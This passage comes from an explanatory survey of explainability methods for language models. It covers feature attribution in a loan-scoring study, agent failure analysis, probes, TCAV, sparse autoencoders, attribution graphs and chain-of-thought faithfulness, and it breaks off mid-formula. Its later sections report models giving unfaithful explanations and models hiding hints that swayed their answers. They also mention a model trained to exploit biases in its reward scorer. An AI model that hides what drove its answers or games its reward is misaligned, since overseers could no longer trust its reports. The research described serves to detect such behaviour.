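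Adding a term for each pair would separate the two cases, but a context of 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs. Kang, Butler and colleagues introduced SPEX in 2025, a method that assumes only a few combinations matter. It chooses the omissions so that each important combination leaves a recognisable pattern in the outputs, then identifies the combinations with methods for decoding noisy messages. The researchers reported that SPEX works on inputs of about 1,000 units and predicts the model's output up to 20% better than attributions without interactions.

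ProxySPEX, from the same group, needs about a tenth as many runs. It omits random sets of units from the input, fits boosted trees to the language model's outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees. This works because important combinations of several units usually contain smaller combinations that also matter, and trees can find those first. The accuracy of the explanation depends on how well the trees imitate the language model.

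### The loan study

AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, applied the same attribution method to LightGBM, an older kind of model, and to three small language models. They used about 396,000 loans from LendingClub, an American online lender, with 21 features per loan. LightGBM learned from 80% of the loans. The language models received no examples, only a prompt that listed the features and asked for the probability of full repayment. Because the language models answered with a number, the attribution method didn't require measuring the similarity of texts.

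They ran SHAP with permutation sampling on 250 loans. For each loan they used four random orders of the features and five background borrowers, which they count as 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 runs, or 110,000 for all 250 loans. That count is probably too low, because their rule for choosing the number of orders is based on about 42 altered records per order instead of 22.

The first row of the table shows how well each model ranked repaid loans above defaulted ones. The other rows show how much each feature contributed on average, according to SHAP.

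| | LightGBM | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Sub-grade | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| Grade | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.025 |
| Interest rate | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.005 |
| Annual income | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.006 |

The grade is LendingClub's risk rating, from A to G, and the sub-grade divides each letter into five steps. LightGBM relied mostly on the sub-grade and the language models on the grade. A higher interest rate raised LightGBM's predicted chance of repayment and lowered the chance predicted by all three language models. AlMarri and colleagues conclude that language models may use internal representations that differ from the logic of classical models.

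Redundant features could produce both differences. The sub-grade C3 already contains the grade C, and a lender normally sets the interest rate by the same rating. As with debt and instalment earlier, suppose that sub-grade $s$ and interest rate $r$, on suitable scales, are equal for every past loan. The models $-s$, $-r$ and $-3s+2r$ then make the same predictions. For a borrower with $s = r = 3$ and an average of 2 on both features, the SHAP scores are:

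| Model | Sub-grade | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| $-s$ | −1 | 0 |
| $-r$ | 0 | −1 |
| $-3s+2r$ | −3 | +2 |

In the third model, a higher interest rate counts in the borrower's favour, as it did in LightGBM. There may also be a real reason for this, because AlMarri and colleagues removed each loan's date and interest rates change over time. Among loans with the same sub-grade, the rate may therefore partly indicate when LendingClub made the loan.

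SHAP's altered loans add to the problem, because they can combine grade A with sub-grade E4, which no real application does.

Redundancy doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because models that differed only in how they used redundant columns would make the same predictions, and these models didn't. The borrower's use of available credit also scored 0.044 for Gemma and 0.018 for LightGBM, and no other column closely duplicates it. A better comparison would add or remove grade, sub-grade and interest rate together. AlMarri and colleagues didn't try this, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement would remain.

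In a separate prompt, each language model also answered whether a feature would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all. All three answered that a higher debt-to-income ratio hurts the applicant. But Gemma's SHAP scores were positive at high ratios, so its answer didn't match its behaviour on the 250 loans. However, the prompt was about the effect on the application in general, not on Gemma's own predictions, so Gemma may well have given a correct fact about lending that it failed to apply.

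### Other financial data and a newer model

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, used four small language models and added two tasks, predicting bankruptcies of Polish companies and lapses of financial licences in Hong Kong. For each numerical feature, the researchers checked whether higher values went with higher SHAP scores, lower scores or neither, and compared the result with the model's own answer. When they also asked the model for a reason, agreement ranged from 29% for Qwen to 57% for Gemma, averaged over the tasks. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%.

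The language models' SHAP scores had the same direction as LightGBM's for 55% to 60% of features, depending on the task, where chance would give 50%. Poor prediction explains some of the disagreement. On the licence task, two of the four models ranked cases worse than chance, so there was little reason to expect them to use the features as LightGBM did. The researchers suspect that the models respond to the ordinary meaning of column names such as "profit", and suggest hiding the names to test this.

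These models all have fewer than ten billion parameters and date from 2024. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model that Anthropic released in February 2026. Instead of computing attributions, they looked for a global surrogate, a simpler model that people could inspect in place of the language model. They put a whole table of labelled examples in the prompt and asked Claude for the missing labels, without letting it run any code. On tables with two columns, a standard method that labels points by their distance from known examples matched 91.6% of Claude's answers. On the real tables, which had more columns, the best of 252 simpler models matched only 64.8%. A global surrogate therefore worked only on the simplest tables.

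Claude's accuracy also fell as columns were added, while eight conventional methods stayed level or improved. Claude could still find and copy a given column among 60 others, so it had no trouble reading the table.

Garnelo and Czarnecki also found that some of Claude's answers did not come from the prompt. They removed every example of one class from a table and asked Claude to label cases from that class. A method that learns only from the prompt must get all of these wrong, because no example in the prompt has the right label. Claude got nearly all of them right on two famous datasets, evidently because the datasets were in its training data. An attribution would still have divided the credit for these answers among the columns of the prompt.

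### What users get from it

Input attribution is arguably still the practical tool for users. It can run on a model that returns only text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that someone other than the developer can choose the altered prompts, which makes it harder for the developer to hide bad behaviour. Their method, MExGen, also predicted the effect of deletions better than the models' own rankings did. When DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, ranked the parts of an article by importance to its summary, its rankings scored 10.5 on one dataset and 13.5 on the other, compared with 12.7 and 14.1 for MExGen's best rankings. Input attribution is probably enough for someone checking whether a summary rests on a certain paragraph.

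Critics, including Barez and colleagues, argue that attribution doesn't explain the model's reasoning. Monteiro Paes and colleagues themselves accept that such explanations don't fully describe how a model produces its output. Attribution is also harder in practice when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. If the analyst deletes the late payments from the prompt but keeps the written reasoning, which already mentions them, the model's verdict will hardly change. If the model writes new reasoning for each altered prompt, every run takes much more computation. Naudot and colleagues suggest scoring each step of the reasoning as a unit. Researchers who have access to the model's weights can also use AttnLRP, but it too explains the output only in terms of tokens.

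Both verdicts seem right, because they concern different questions. A lender can use an attribution to find which sentence to verify, but not to check whether the model added up the debts correctly.

### Agents

An agent is a language model that acts in steps. It might look up a credit record, write down the income, calculate a ratio and send a decision. Suppose it records a monthly income as an annual one in its second step. Each later step follows logically from the one before, and the agent refuses the applicant. An attribution for the last step would point to the wrong income figure in the agent's notes, and someone would have to work backwards from there to find the mistake in the second step.

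*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares explanations of single predictions with explanations of agents' runs. The single predictions came from small classifiers that sorted job advertisements into IT and other work. After slight changes to the data, the ranking of important words stayed much the same for a logistic regression on word frequencies (a rank correlation of 0.86) but changed more for a small neural network (0.61). Neither classifier was a large language model, so the 0.86 does not measure how stable attributions are for one.

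For agents, the researchers used 50 airline customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking, and 33 tasks that required searching the web. Another language model, GPT-5, read the log of each run and marked which of six kinds of fault it contained. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to predict success on the airline tasks from these marks, and applied SHAP to it. SHAP gave the highest scores to losing sight of the user's aim, losing track of the current state of the task, and using tools incorrectly.

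Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attribution can't reliably locate the failure in a particular run. But their regression received only six yes-or-no marks per run, with no information about the order of events, and no method could have recovered the failing step from those marks. They did not try scoring the agent's steps directly.

Reading the logs gave more specific results. On the airline tasks, GPT-5 found that the agent had lost track of the state in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones, a ratio of 2.7. Runs with this fault succeeded 37.5% of the time, and runs without it 73.5%. The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, but the paper's summary lists 22 failures and 28 successes. With so few runs, the ratio is a rough estimate. It also doesn't show that the fault caused the failures, since harder tasks may cause both. The web tasks had only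 two successes, too few for a useful comparison.

A score for a whole run doesn't show which step caused a failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested whether automatic methods could find the agent and step responsible. They collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents work together, and people labeled each failure for comparison. The best automatic method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases, but the right step in only 14.2%. Newer models may do better, but the result is a reason to check a language model's reading of a log before relying on it.

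A more direct test is to return to a suspected step, correct it, and let the agent continue. If the corrected runs usually succeed and uncorrected reruns from the same point usually fail, the step mattered. This requires a saved copy of the agent's surroundings before the step, and many reruns, because the agent's later choices are partly random. The test works in a simulated airline office, but a real agent may already have done something that can't be undone, such as cancelling a ticket.

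## Can the inside of a network be read in human concepts?

If a language model adds up an applicant's debts without writing out the sum, the total exists only in its unlabelled activations. To check the total, someone would have to find it among thousands of numbers and show that the model uses it. Researchers first studied this problem in image classifiers, and several of their methods are now used on large language models.

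### Linear probes

The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts a concept from a network's activations. To look for late payments in the lender's network, an analyst runs the network on past applicants, records the activations $h$ at one layer, and fits a logistic regression with weights $w$ that predicts from $h$ who paid late. The network stays unchanged. If the probe is accurate for new applicants, the activations contain information about late payments, and $w$ is a direction along which to read it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained such probes at each layer of an image classifier. Probes for colours were accurate throughout the network, while probes for objects became more accurate in later layers.

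An accurate probe does not show that the network uses the concept. Suppose a layer has one activation that tracks income and another that tracks the postcode, and the later layers calculate the risk from income alone. A probe can read the postcode perfectly, even though changing the postcode activation would never change a decision. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work for this point and for a second problem, which is that the probe itself may have learned the concept. One check is to train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those equally well, the original probe's accuracy is poor evidence that the network represents the concept.

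### Testing with concept activation vectors

TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, takes a probe's direction and measures whether the output responds to it. Kim and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", the analyst collects photos of striped things and a set of random photos, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The vector $v$, of length 1, is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets and points towards the stripes. For each zebra photo $x$, with activations $h$, the analyst then calculates the slope of the zebra score $f_c$ in that direction:

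$$S(x) = \nabla f_c(h)\cdot v, \qquad \text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{zebra photos with } S(x)>0}{\text{all zebra photos}}$$

For example, suppose a layer has two activations, the gradient is (2, −1) and $v$ is (0.6, 0.8). Then $S = 1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$. Because $S$ is positive, a small push towards stripes would raise the zebra score for this photo. If 80 of 100 zebra photos have a positive slope, the TCAV score is 0.8, a global explanation of the class.

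Even a random set of photos produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random photos, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed a result in which dots seemed important for zebras. In the results that passed, stripes were always the most important of the textures they compared. The method also found that "female" mattered for aprons and, using only 30 pictures per concept, that "arms" mattered for dumbbells.

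To test TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues printed captions on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each on data with a different share of wrong captions, and then measured accuracy on photos without captions, where a network that relied on captions should do badly. For cabs, accuracy stayed high in all four networks, and TCAV correctly gave the picture a higher score than the caption. For cucumbers, accuracy rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did TCAV's score for the picture. Fifty people tried to tell from saliency maps, including maps made with Integrated Gradients, which concept mattered more to two of the networks. They were right 52% of the time, about what guessing would achieve, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

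TCAV can also help explain errors. A network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. TCAV pointed to a possible reason, since a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with higher grades had a fairly high score for grade 1.

The score counts only whether each slope is positive, so a slope of 0.001 in every zebra photo gives a score of 1, while a large positive slope in only 60% of them gives 0.6. *Best of both worlds* (2021) adds that even a large slope does not measure the concept's role in the decision, because the levelling-off that makes plain gradients unreliable also affects TCAV. The direction also depends on what the example photos have in common. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a direction learned from photos of chief executives, pinstripes came first. In a credit model, a direction learned from low-income applicants could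 similarly track their postcodes.

TCAV needs only activations and slopes, so people can compute it on a language model once they choose an output token to explain. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) lists several extensions, including one that derives concept vectors from text. But all of these methods test only concepts that somebody already thought of.

### One neuron, several concepts

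Olah's group at OpenAI tried to find the concepts by examining the neurons of an image network. Some neurons respond to curves at a particular orientation. Their incoming weights show that earlier neurons that detect fragments of such a curve increase the response, while those that detect conflicting orientations decrease it. These curve detectors and their connections form a circuit that people can follow in terms of lines and curves.

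The approach does not work well for language models, because most of their neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron.

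Suppose a layer with two neurons has to encode three concepts: late payments, chess and French. It can represent them as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. To read a concept, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in that concept's direction and adds the results.

| Concepts in the text | Activations | Late payments reading | Chess reading | French reading |
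|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Chess | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Chess and French | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first neuron's value changes with all three concepts, so no single concept describes it. The next layer can still identify which concepts are present by replacing negative readings with zero. This fails when all three occur together and cancel out, so superposition works only if few concepts are present at a time. That is plausible for language, since most sentences involve very few of the concepts a model represents.

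### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions from the activations alone, without labelled examples. It rewrites the activations $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh+b), \qquad \hat h = c + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1, and $z_i$ is the strength of entry $i$. In the common version, training adjusts $W$, $b$, $c$ and the directions to minimise the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, averaged over the activations from a large body of text:

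$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i$$

If the dictionary contains the three directions in the example, the autoencoder can write the activations (−1, 0) exactly as 1 × chess + 1 × French. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.2. Reducing both strengths to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.19 (0.01 from the error and 0.18 from the penalty), so the penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate the strengths of the concepts it finds. A variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ entries with the highest scores.

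After training, people read the passages on which an entry is most active and give it a label that fits, such as "late payments". With TCAV, an analyst chooses a concept and then looks for its direction, whereas an autoencoder finds a direction that someone then has to interpret. An autoencoder can therefore find concepts nobody expected, but the labels are guesses.

A label that fits the passages where an entry is most active may still fail when one of them is reworded. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK autoencoders on OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 and measured how often an entry that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. For rare entries, the average fell from 64.5% with $k = 32$ to 49.7% with $k = 128$. Dictionary size made little difference. An entry that only just makes the top $k$ can drop out when rewording slightly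 changes the scores. Entries closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

Some rare entries may stand for a particular wording, in which case they should disappear when the wording changes. Reconstruction error fell as $k$ rose, so judging the autoencoders by reconstruction alone would have favored those with less stable entries. Huang and colleagues raised the stability of rare entries by 8.8 percentage points with a training objective that keeps these entries ranked above competing entries on paraphrases.

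### Activation patching

A dictionary entry can have the same weakness as a probe, because the model may not use what the entry represents. Activation patching tests this by inserting activation values from one run of a model into another. Zhang and colleagues used pairs of sentences that call for different next words, "is" or "are", as in "The report on the loans" and "The reports on the loans". They took values from one sentence, the donor, and changed the activations $h_r$ of the other, the recipient:

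$$\tilde h_r = h_r + \sum_{i\in G}(z_{d,i}-z_{r,i})\,d_i$$

Here $G$ is a small group of dictionary entries suspected of representing singular and plural, and $z_d$ and $z_r$ are their strengths in the donor and recipient sentences. Suppose the patch changes the log-odds of "is" over "are" from 2 to −1. The effect is then 3 units, and the model now gives the donor's answer, "are", for the recipient sentence.

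The result of a patch can depend on its strength. Zhang and colleagues recalculated the entries' strengths by a different method and compared the new patches with the originals on 304 inputs to a Llama model. The original patches had transferred the donor's answer in 175 cases. When the researchers rescaled the new patches to the same overall size as the originals, 11 of these transfers failed and one other input gained a transfer. When they instead matched the patches' effect on the model's whole next-word distribution, every decision was the same as with the original patches. Earlier studies they cite found that a patch can also act through a dormant pathway, which the model doesn't normally use. A successful patch is better evidence than an accurate probe that the model uses the information, but researchers should check that the result holds at other strengths.

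### Attribution graphs

Patching tests parts that someone already suspects. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, instead map how thousands of internal features combine to produce one output token. They use a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the outputs of a transformer's MLPs:

$$a_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\mathrm{enc}}_\ell h_\ell), \qquad \hat y_\ell = \sum_{\ell'\le\ell} W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{\ell'\to\ell}\,a_{\ell'}$$

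JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. $a_\ell$ contains the strengths of the internal features that take their input from layer $\ell$, and $\hat y_\ell$ approximates that layer's MLP output. An internal feature can contribute to the approximation for its own layer and all later ones. As with a sparse autoencoder, training minimises a reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a more readable model, but not an exact copy. For a small 18-layer model, the replacement with the largest transcoder had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original had completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. To study a single prompt, the researchers add the remaining errors back in and hold the attention weights fixed. The output then matches the original exactly, though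 the replacement may compute it differently.

With attention fixed, the contribution of internal feature $s$ to internal feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of their connection on this prompt. The contributions to $t$ add up to the total that JumpReLU compares with its threshold, much as weight times value adds up to the log-odds in a logistic regression. Drawing the contributions as arrows gives an attribution graph. Software typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes, at the cost of a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. This still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so people group similar nodes by hand. The graph shows what information attention carried between tokens, but not why attention carried it.

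Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million internal features. For a prompt about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". It also had a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin". To test the path in Claude itself, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated those for California, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

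For "36+59=", the graph showed two parallel calculations. One estimated the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other found the last digit from a memorised fact, that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. The graph for this conversation showed the same two calculations as before and no sign of a carried 1, so Claude's explanation was plausible but apparently unfaithful. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

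The internal feature for 6 plus 9 was also active on text that contained no sums, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the publication year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 plus 9 changed Claude's predicted year to 1998. Because this intervention was in Claude itself, it is stronger evidence for the mechanism than the graph alone.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even for these prompts, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms. A trained person usually needs one or two hours to understand a graph, plus time for interventions, and each graph explains a single token. The method is practical for investigating a suspicious answer but not for explaining every refusal letter.

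### Comparisons with simpler methods

Sparse autoencoders take a lot of computation to train, so researchers have tested whether they do useful jobs better than tools that need less. One job is steering, which means adding a concept's direction to the activations while a model writes, so that it writes about that concept. A simpler alternative is to ask for the concept in the prompt. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, reported that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) later reported that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines on the same benchmark, using Gemma-2-9b-it, a Google model from 2024. The autoencoders' earlier poor ranking may therefore not be inherent to the method.

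Sparse autoencoders have done worse at detection. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained detectors on some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and tested them on new ones. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect and did better than detectors built on a few entries from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The team had expected the opposite, because a detector that used only a few entries would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts. Partly because of this result, they gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

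Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two kinds of detector on many datasets, under deliberately difficult conditions. Autoencoders sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. They also seemed promising for finding misleading correlations and badly labelled data, but the researchers then got similar results with simple methods. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that newer autoencoders reconstructed activations better but were no more useful for such tasks. Like the paraphrase tests, this suggests that reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether the entries are useful.

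Defenders of these tools reply that discovering an unexpected concept is a different use from detecting a known one. To train a probe for harmful intent, someone has to suspect harmful intent and label examples of it. Lindsey and colleagues accept that a probe may be enough to test an idea, but expect that finding the right idea will often be harder. They studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. To their surprise, internal features for these biases were active in every conversation with a user, not only where the biases were relevant. Someone could have tested this with a probe, but would have needed a reason to look there.

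The reply is reasonable and consistent with the detection results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* mentions earlier successes of this kind, including removing bias from a classifier, but notes that each study examined a single example and that their comparisons varied in rigour. Discovery is also harder to score, because nobody knows how many mechanisms a tool has missed. Lindsey and colleagues think it quite likely that their method would miss a computation that matters for safety, so a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

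### Reading the words a model is ready to write

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoid the naming problem by using the model's own vocabulary. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, calculates which words a set of activations makes the model more likely to write, now or later in the text. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, in this case of the final layer's activations with respect to those of an earlier layer $\ell$. The researchers average it over 1,000 prompts and over all pairs of a position $t$ and the same or a later position $t'$:

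$$J_\ell = E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Norm rescales the activations, $W_U$ is the model's own table for turning final activations into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Slopes from a single prompt would partly reflect how the model was using a concept in that prompt. Averaging over prompts leaves the model's general tendency to put the concept into words.

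When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When researchers swapped the activations' components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving everything else unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that required a similar unstated step, a swap produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Using both the lens and the earlier attribution graphs, researchers also found cases in rhyming couplets where Claude had selected a rhyme before writing the line, and where changing that rhyme altered the words leading up to it.

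Gurnee and colleagues also built a direction for each unstated step without using the lens, from the average activations on prompts that implied the step. They split each direction into a part made of lens directions and a remainder, and swapped each part separately.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| Part made of lens directions | 61% |
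| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the lens part held fixed | 6% |

The part made of lens directions explained only about 10% to 15% of the original direction's variance. Most of what this conventional method had found therefore had little effect on these answers except through the lens part. This example shows that much of a direction found with a probe can go unused by the model on a given task.

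Even a concept that matters for one task can be irrelevant to another. When Claude read passages in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether Claude had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but Claude still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages.

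The lens can also miss information that the model is using. When Claude continued a text with lines of roughly equal length, it broke the lines in about the right places, but no line lengths appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared there, and swapping them changed the answer. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that routine processing can bypass these directions, while reports and flexible reasoning depend on them.

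They tested this by removing the ten most active lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. In the strongest version of the test, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification barely changed. Performance on mathematical problems fell much less when Claude wrote out its working. This fits the idea that written steps can replace some of the internal ones, though it doesn't show that the written steps are always faithful.

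In its basic form, the lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. Lens directions account for at most 10% of the variance in activations. Swaps also work much less well for some kinds of concept than for others. When the researchers tried to replace countries, months, animals and numbers across 16 types of question, 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer, rising to 101 at double strength. Number swaps worked poorly, either because Claude calculates with small numbers elsewhere or because it represents them in a form that doesn't match the number words. Someone checking whether Claude added up an applicant's debts might therefore see the right total in the lens, but if the total didn't appear, they couldn't conclude that Claude had never calculated it.

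Outsiders have examined some of this work. The term "global workspace" in the title comes from a theory of consciousness, and Anthropic invited two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory to comment. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, report that the work changed partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. But the success rates for Claude come from experiments by Anthropic's own researchers, which outsiders cannot repeat without access to Claude's activations.

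## Can a language model explain itself, or another model?

People who cannot see a language model's activations can still ask the model why it refused a loan, and it will usually give a clear reason in ordinary words. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) classes such a self-explanation as local, like an attribution. But unlike an attribution, which comes from a separate method with a fixed definition, a self-explanation is more text from the same model, and nothing in how the model produces text guarantees that the explanation is true.

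### Reasons, chains of thought and reports

A model can explain its answer after giving it. Suppose a model writes "declined", the lender asks why, and the model cites two late payments. This explanation came after the model chose "declined", so it cannot have caused the refusal. The explanation is faithful if the late payments affected the decision and it leaves out no other important influence. Claude also explained its answer afterward when it said it had carried the 1 in 36 + 59, and that explanation was apparently unfaithful.

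In a chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer. These steps become part of the model's input, so they can influence the answer. To be faithful, a chain of thought must include the steps that led to the answer and omit nothing decisive. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes tests in which Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes or reworded them. How much the answer depended on the chain varied considerably between tasks.

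A model can also report on an internal state, for example that it is "thinking about" debt. To count as introspection in Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), such a report must be accurate and must change if the state changes. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it probably learned this in training and would write the same whatever its activations were. The model must also not have inferred the state by reading its own earlier text, and it must in some way represent the state as its own. A model pushed towards the word "love" could complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with that word without representing the thought as its own.

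### Hints that go unmentioned

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing cues to prompts and checked whether the models' chains of thought mentioned them. According to Young, the cues included an answer attributed to an expert and a pattern in the position of the answers. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

Those models predate reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. In a related experiment, a model learned during training to use hints more often to earn reward, but its chains of thought mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

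Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, some from early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, and then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. An answer counted as influenced if it changed to the one in the hint. Young then used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the chain of thought relied on the hint. For comparison, Young also used a keyword search, followed by a panel of three language models when the search found nothing.

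| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer obtained by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
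| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

(The sixth hint, which reordered the options, added no text that a chain of thought could cite.)

By Claude's judgement, the rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation, since two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

The two ways of judging give the most different results for the hint involving a professor. A chain of thought that mentions the professor but argues for the answer on other grounds passes a keyword search, but a stricter judge may reject it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its earlier rate, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser judge and changes to the model may all have contributed. These rates are therefore hard to compare across studies, but in all of them models often fail to acknowledge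 hints that influence their answers.

People who see only the final answer learn even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a hint influenced the model, the chain of thought contained words from the hint but the final answer did not. The reverse happened in 0.5%. Young interprets a similar gap as suppression, but final answers to multiple-choice questions may be too short to mention much. Matching keywords also doesn't show whether the model used the hint or just repeated the prompt.

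Planted hints are artificial, and unfaithful chains of thought seem to be less common without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found some unfaithful chains of thought on ordinary prompts, at fairly low rates.

### Changing one concept at a time

A hint test looks for a single planted influence. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) instead compares all the concepts a model cites with all those that affect its answer. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and it preferred the woman in 74% of trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, skills and personal traits, but never gender.

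To test many questions, the researchers had another language model list the concepts in each question and write versions with one concept changed or removed. They defined the effect of concept $C$ on question $x$ as

$$\mathrm{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_j)\,\|\,P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

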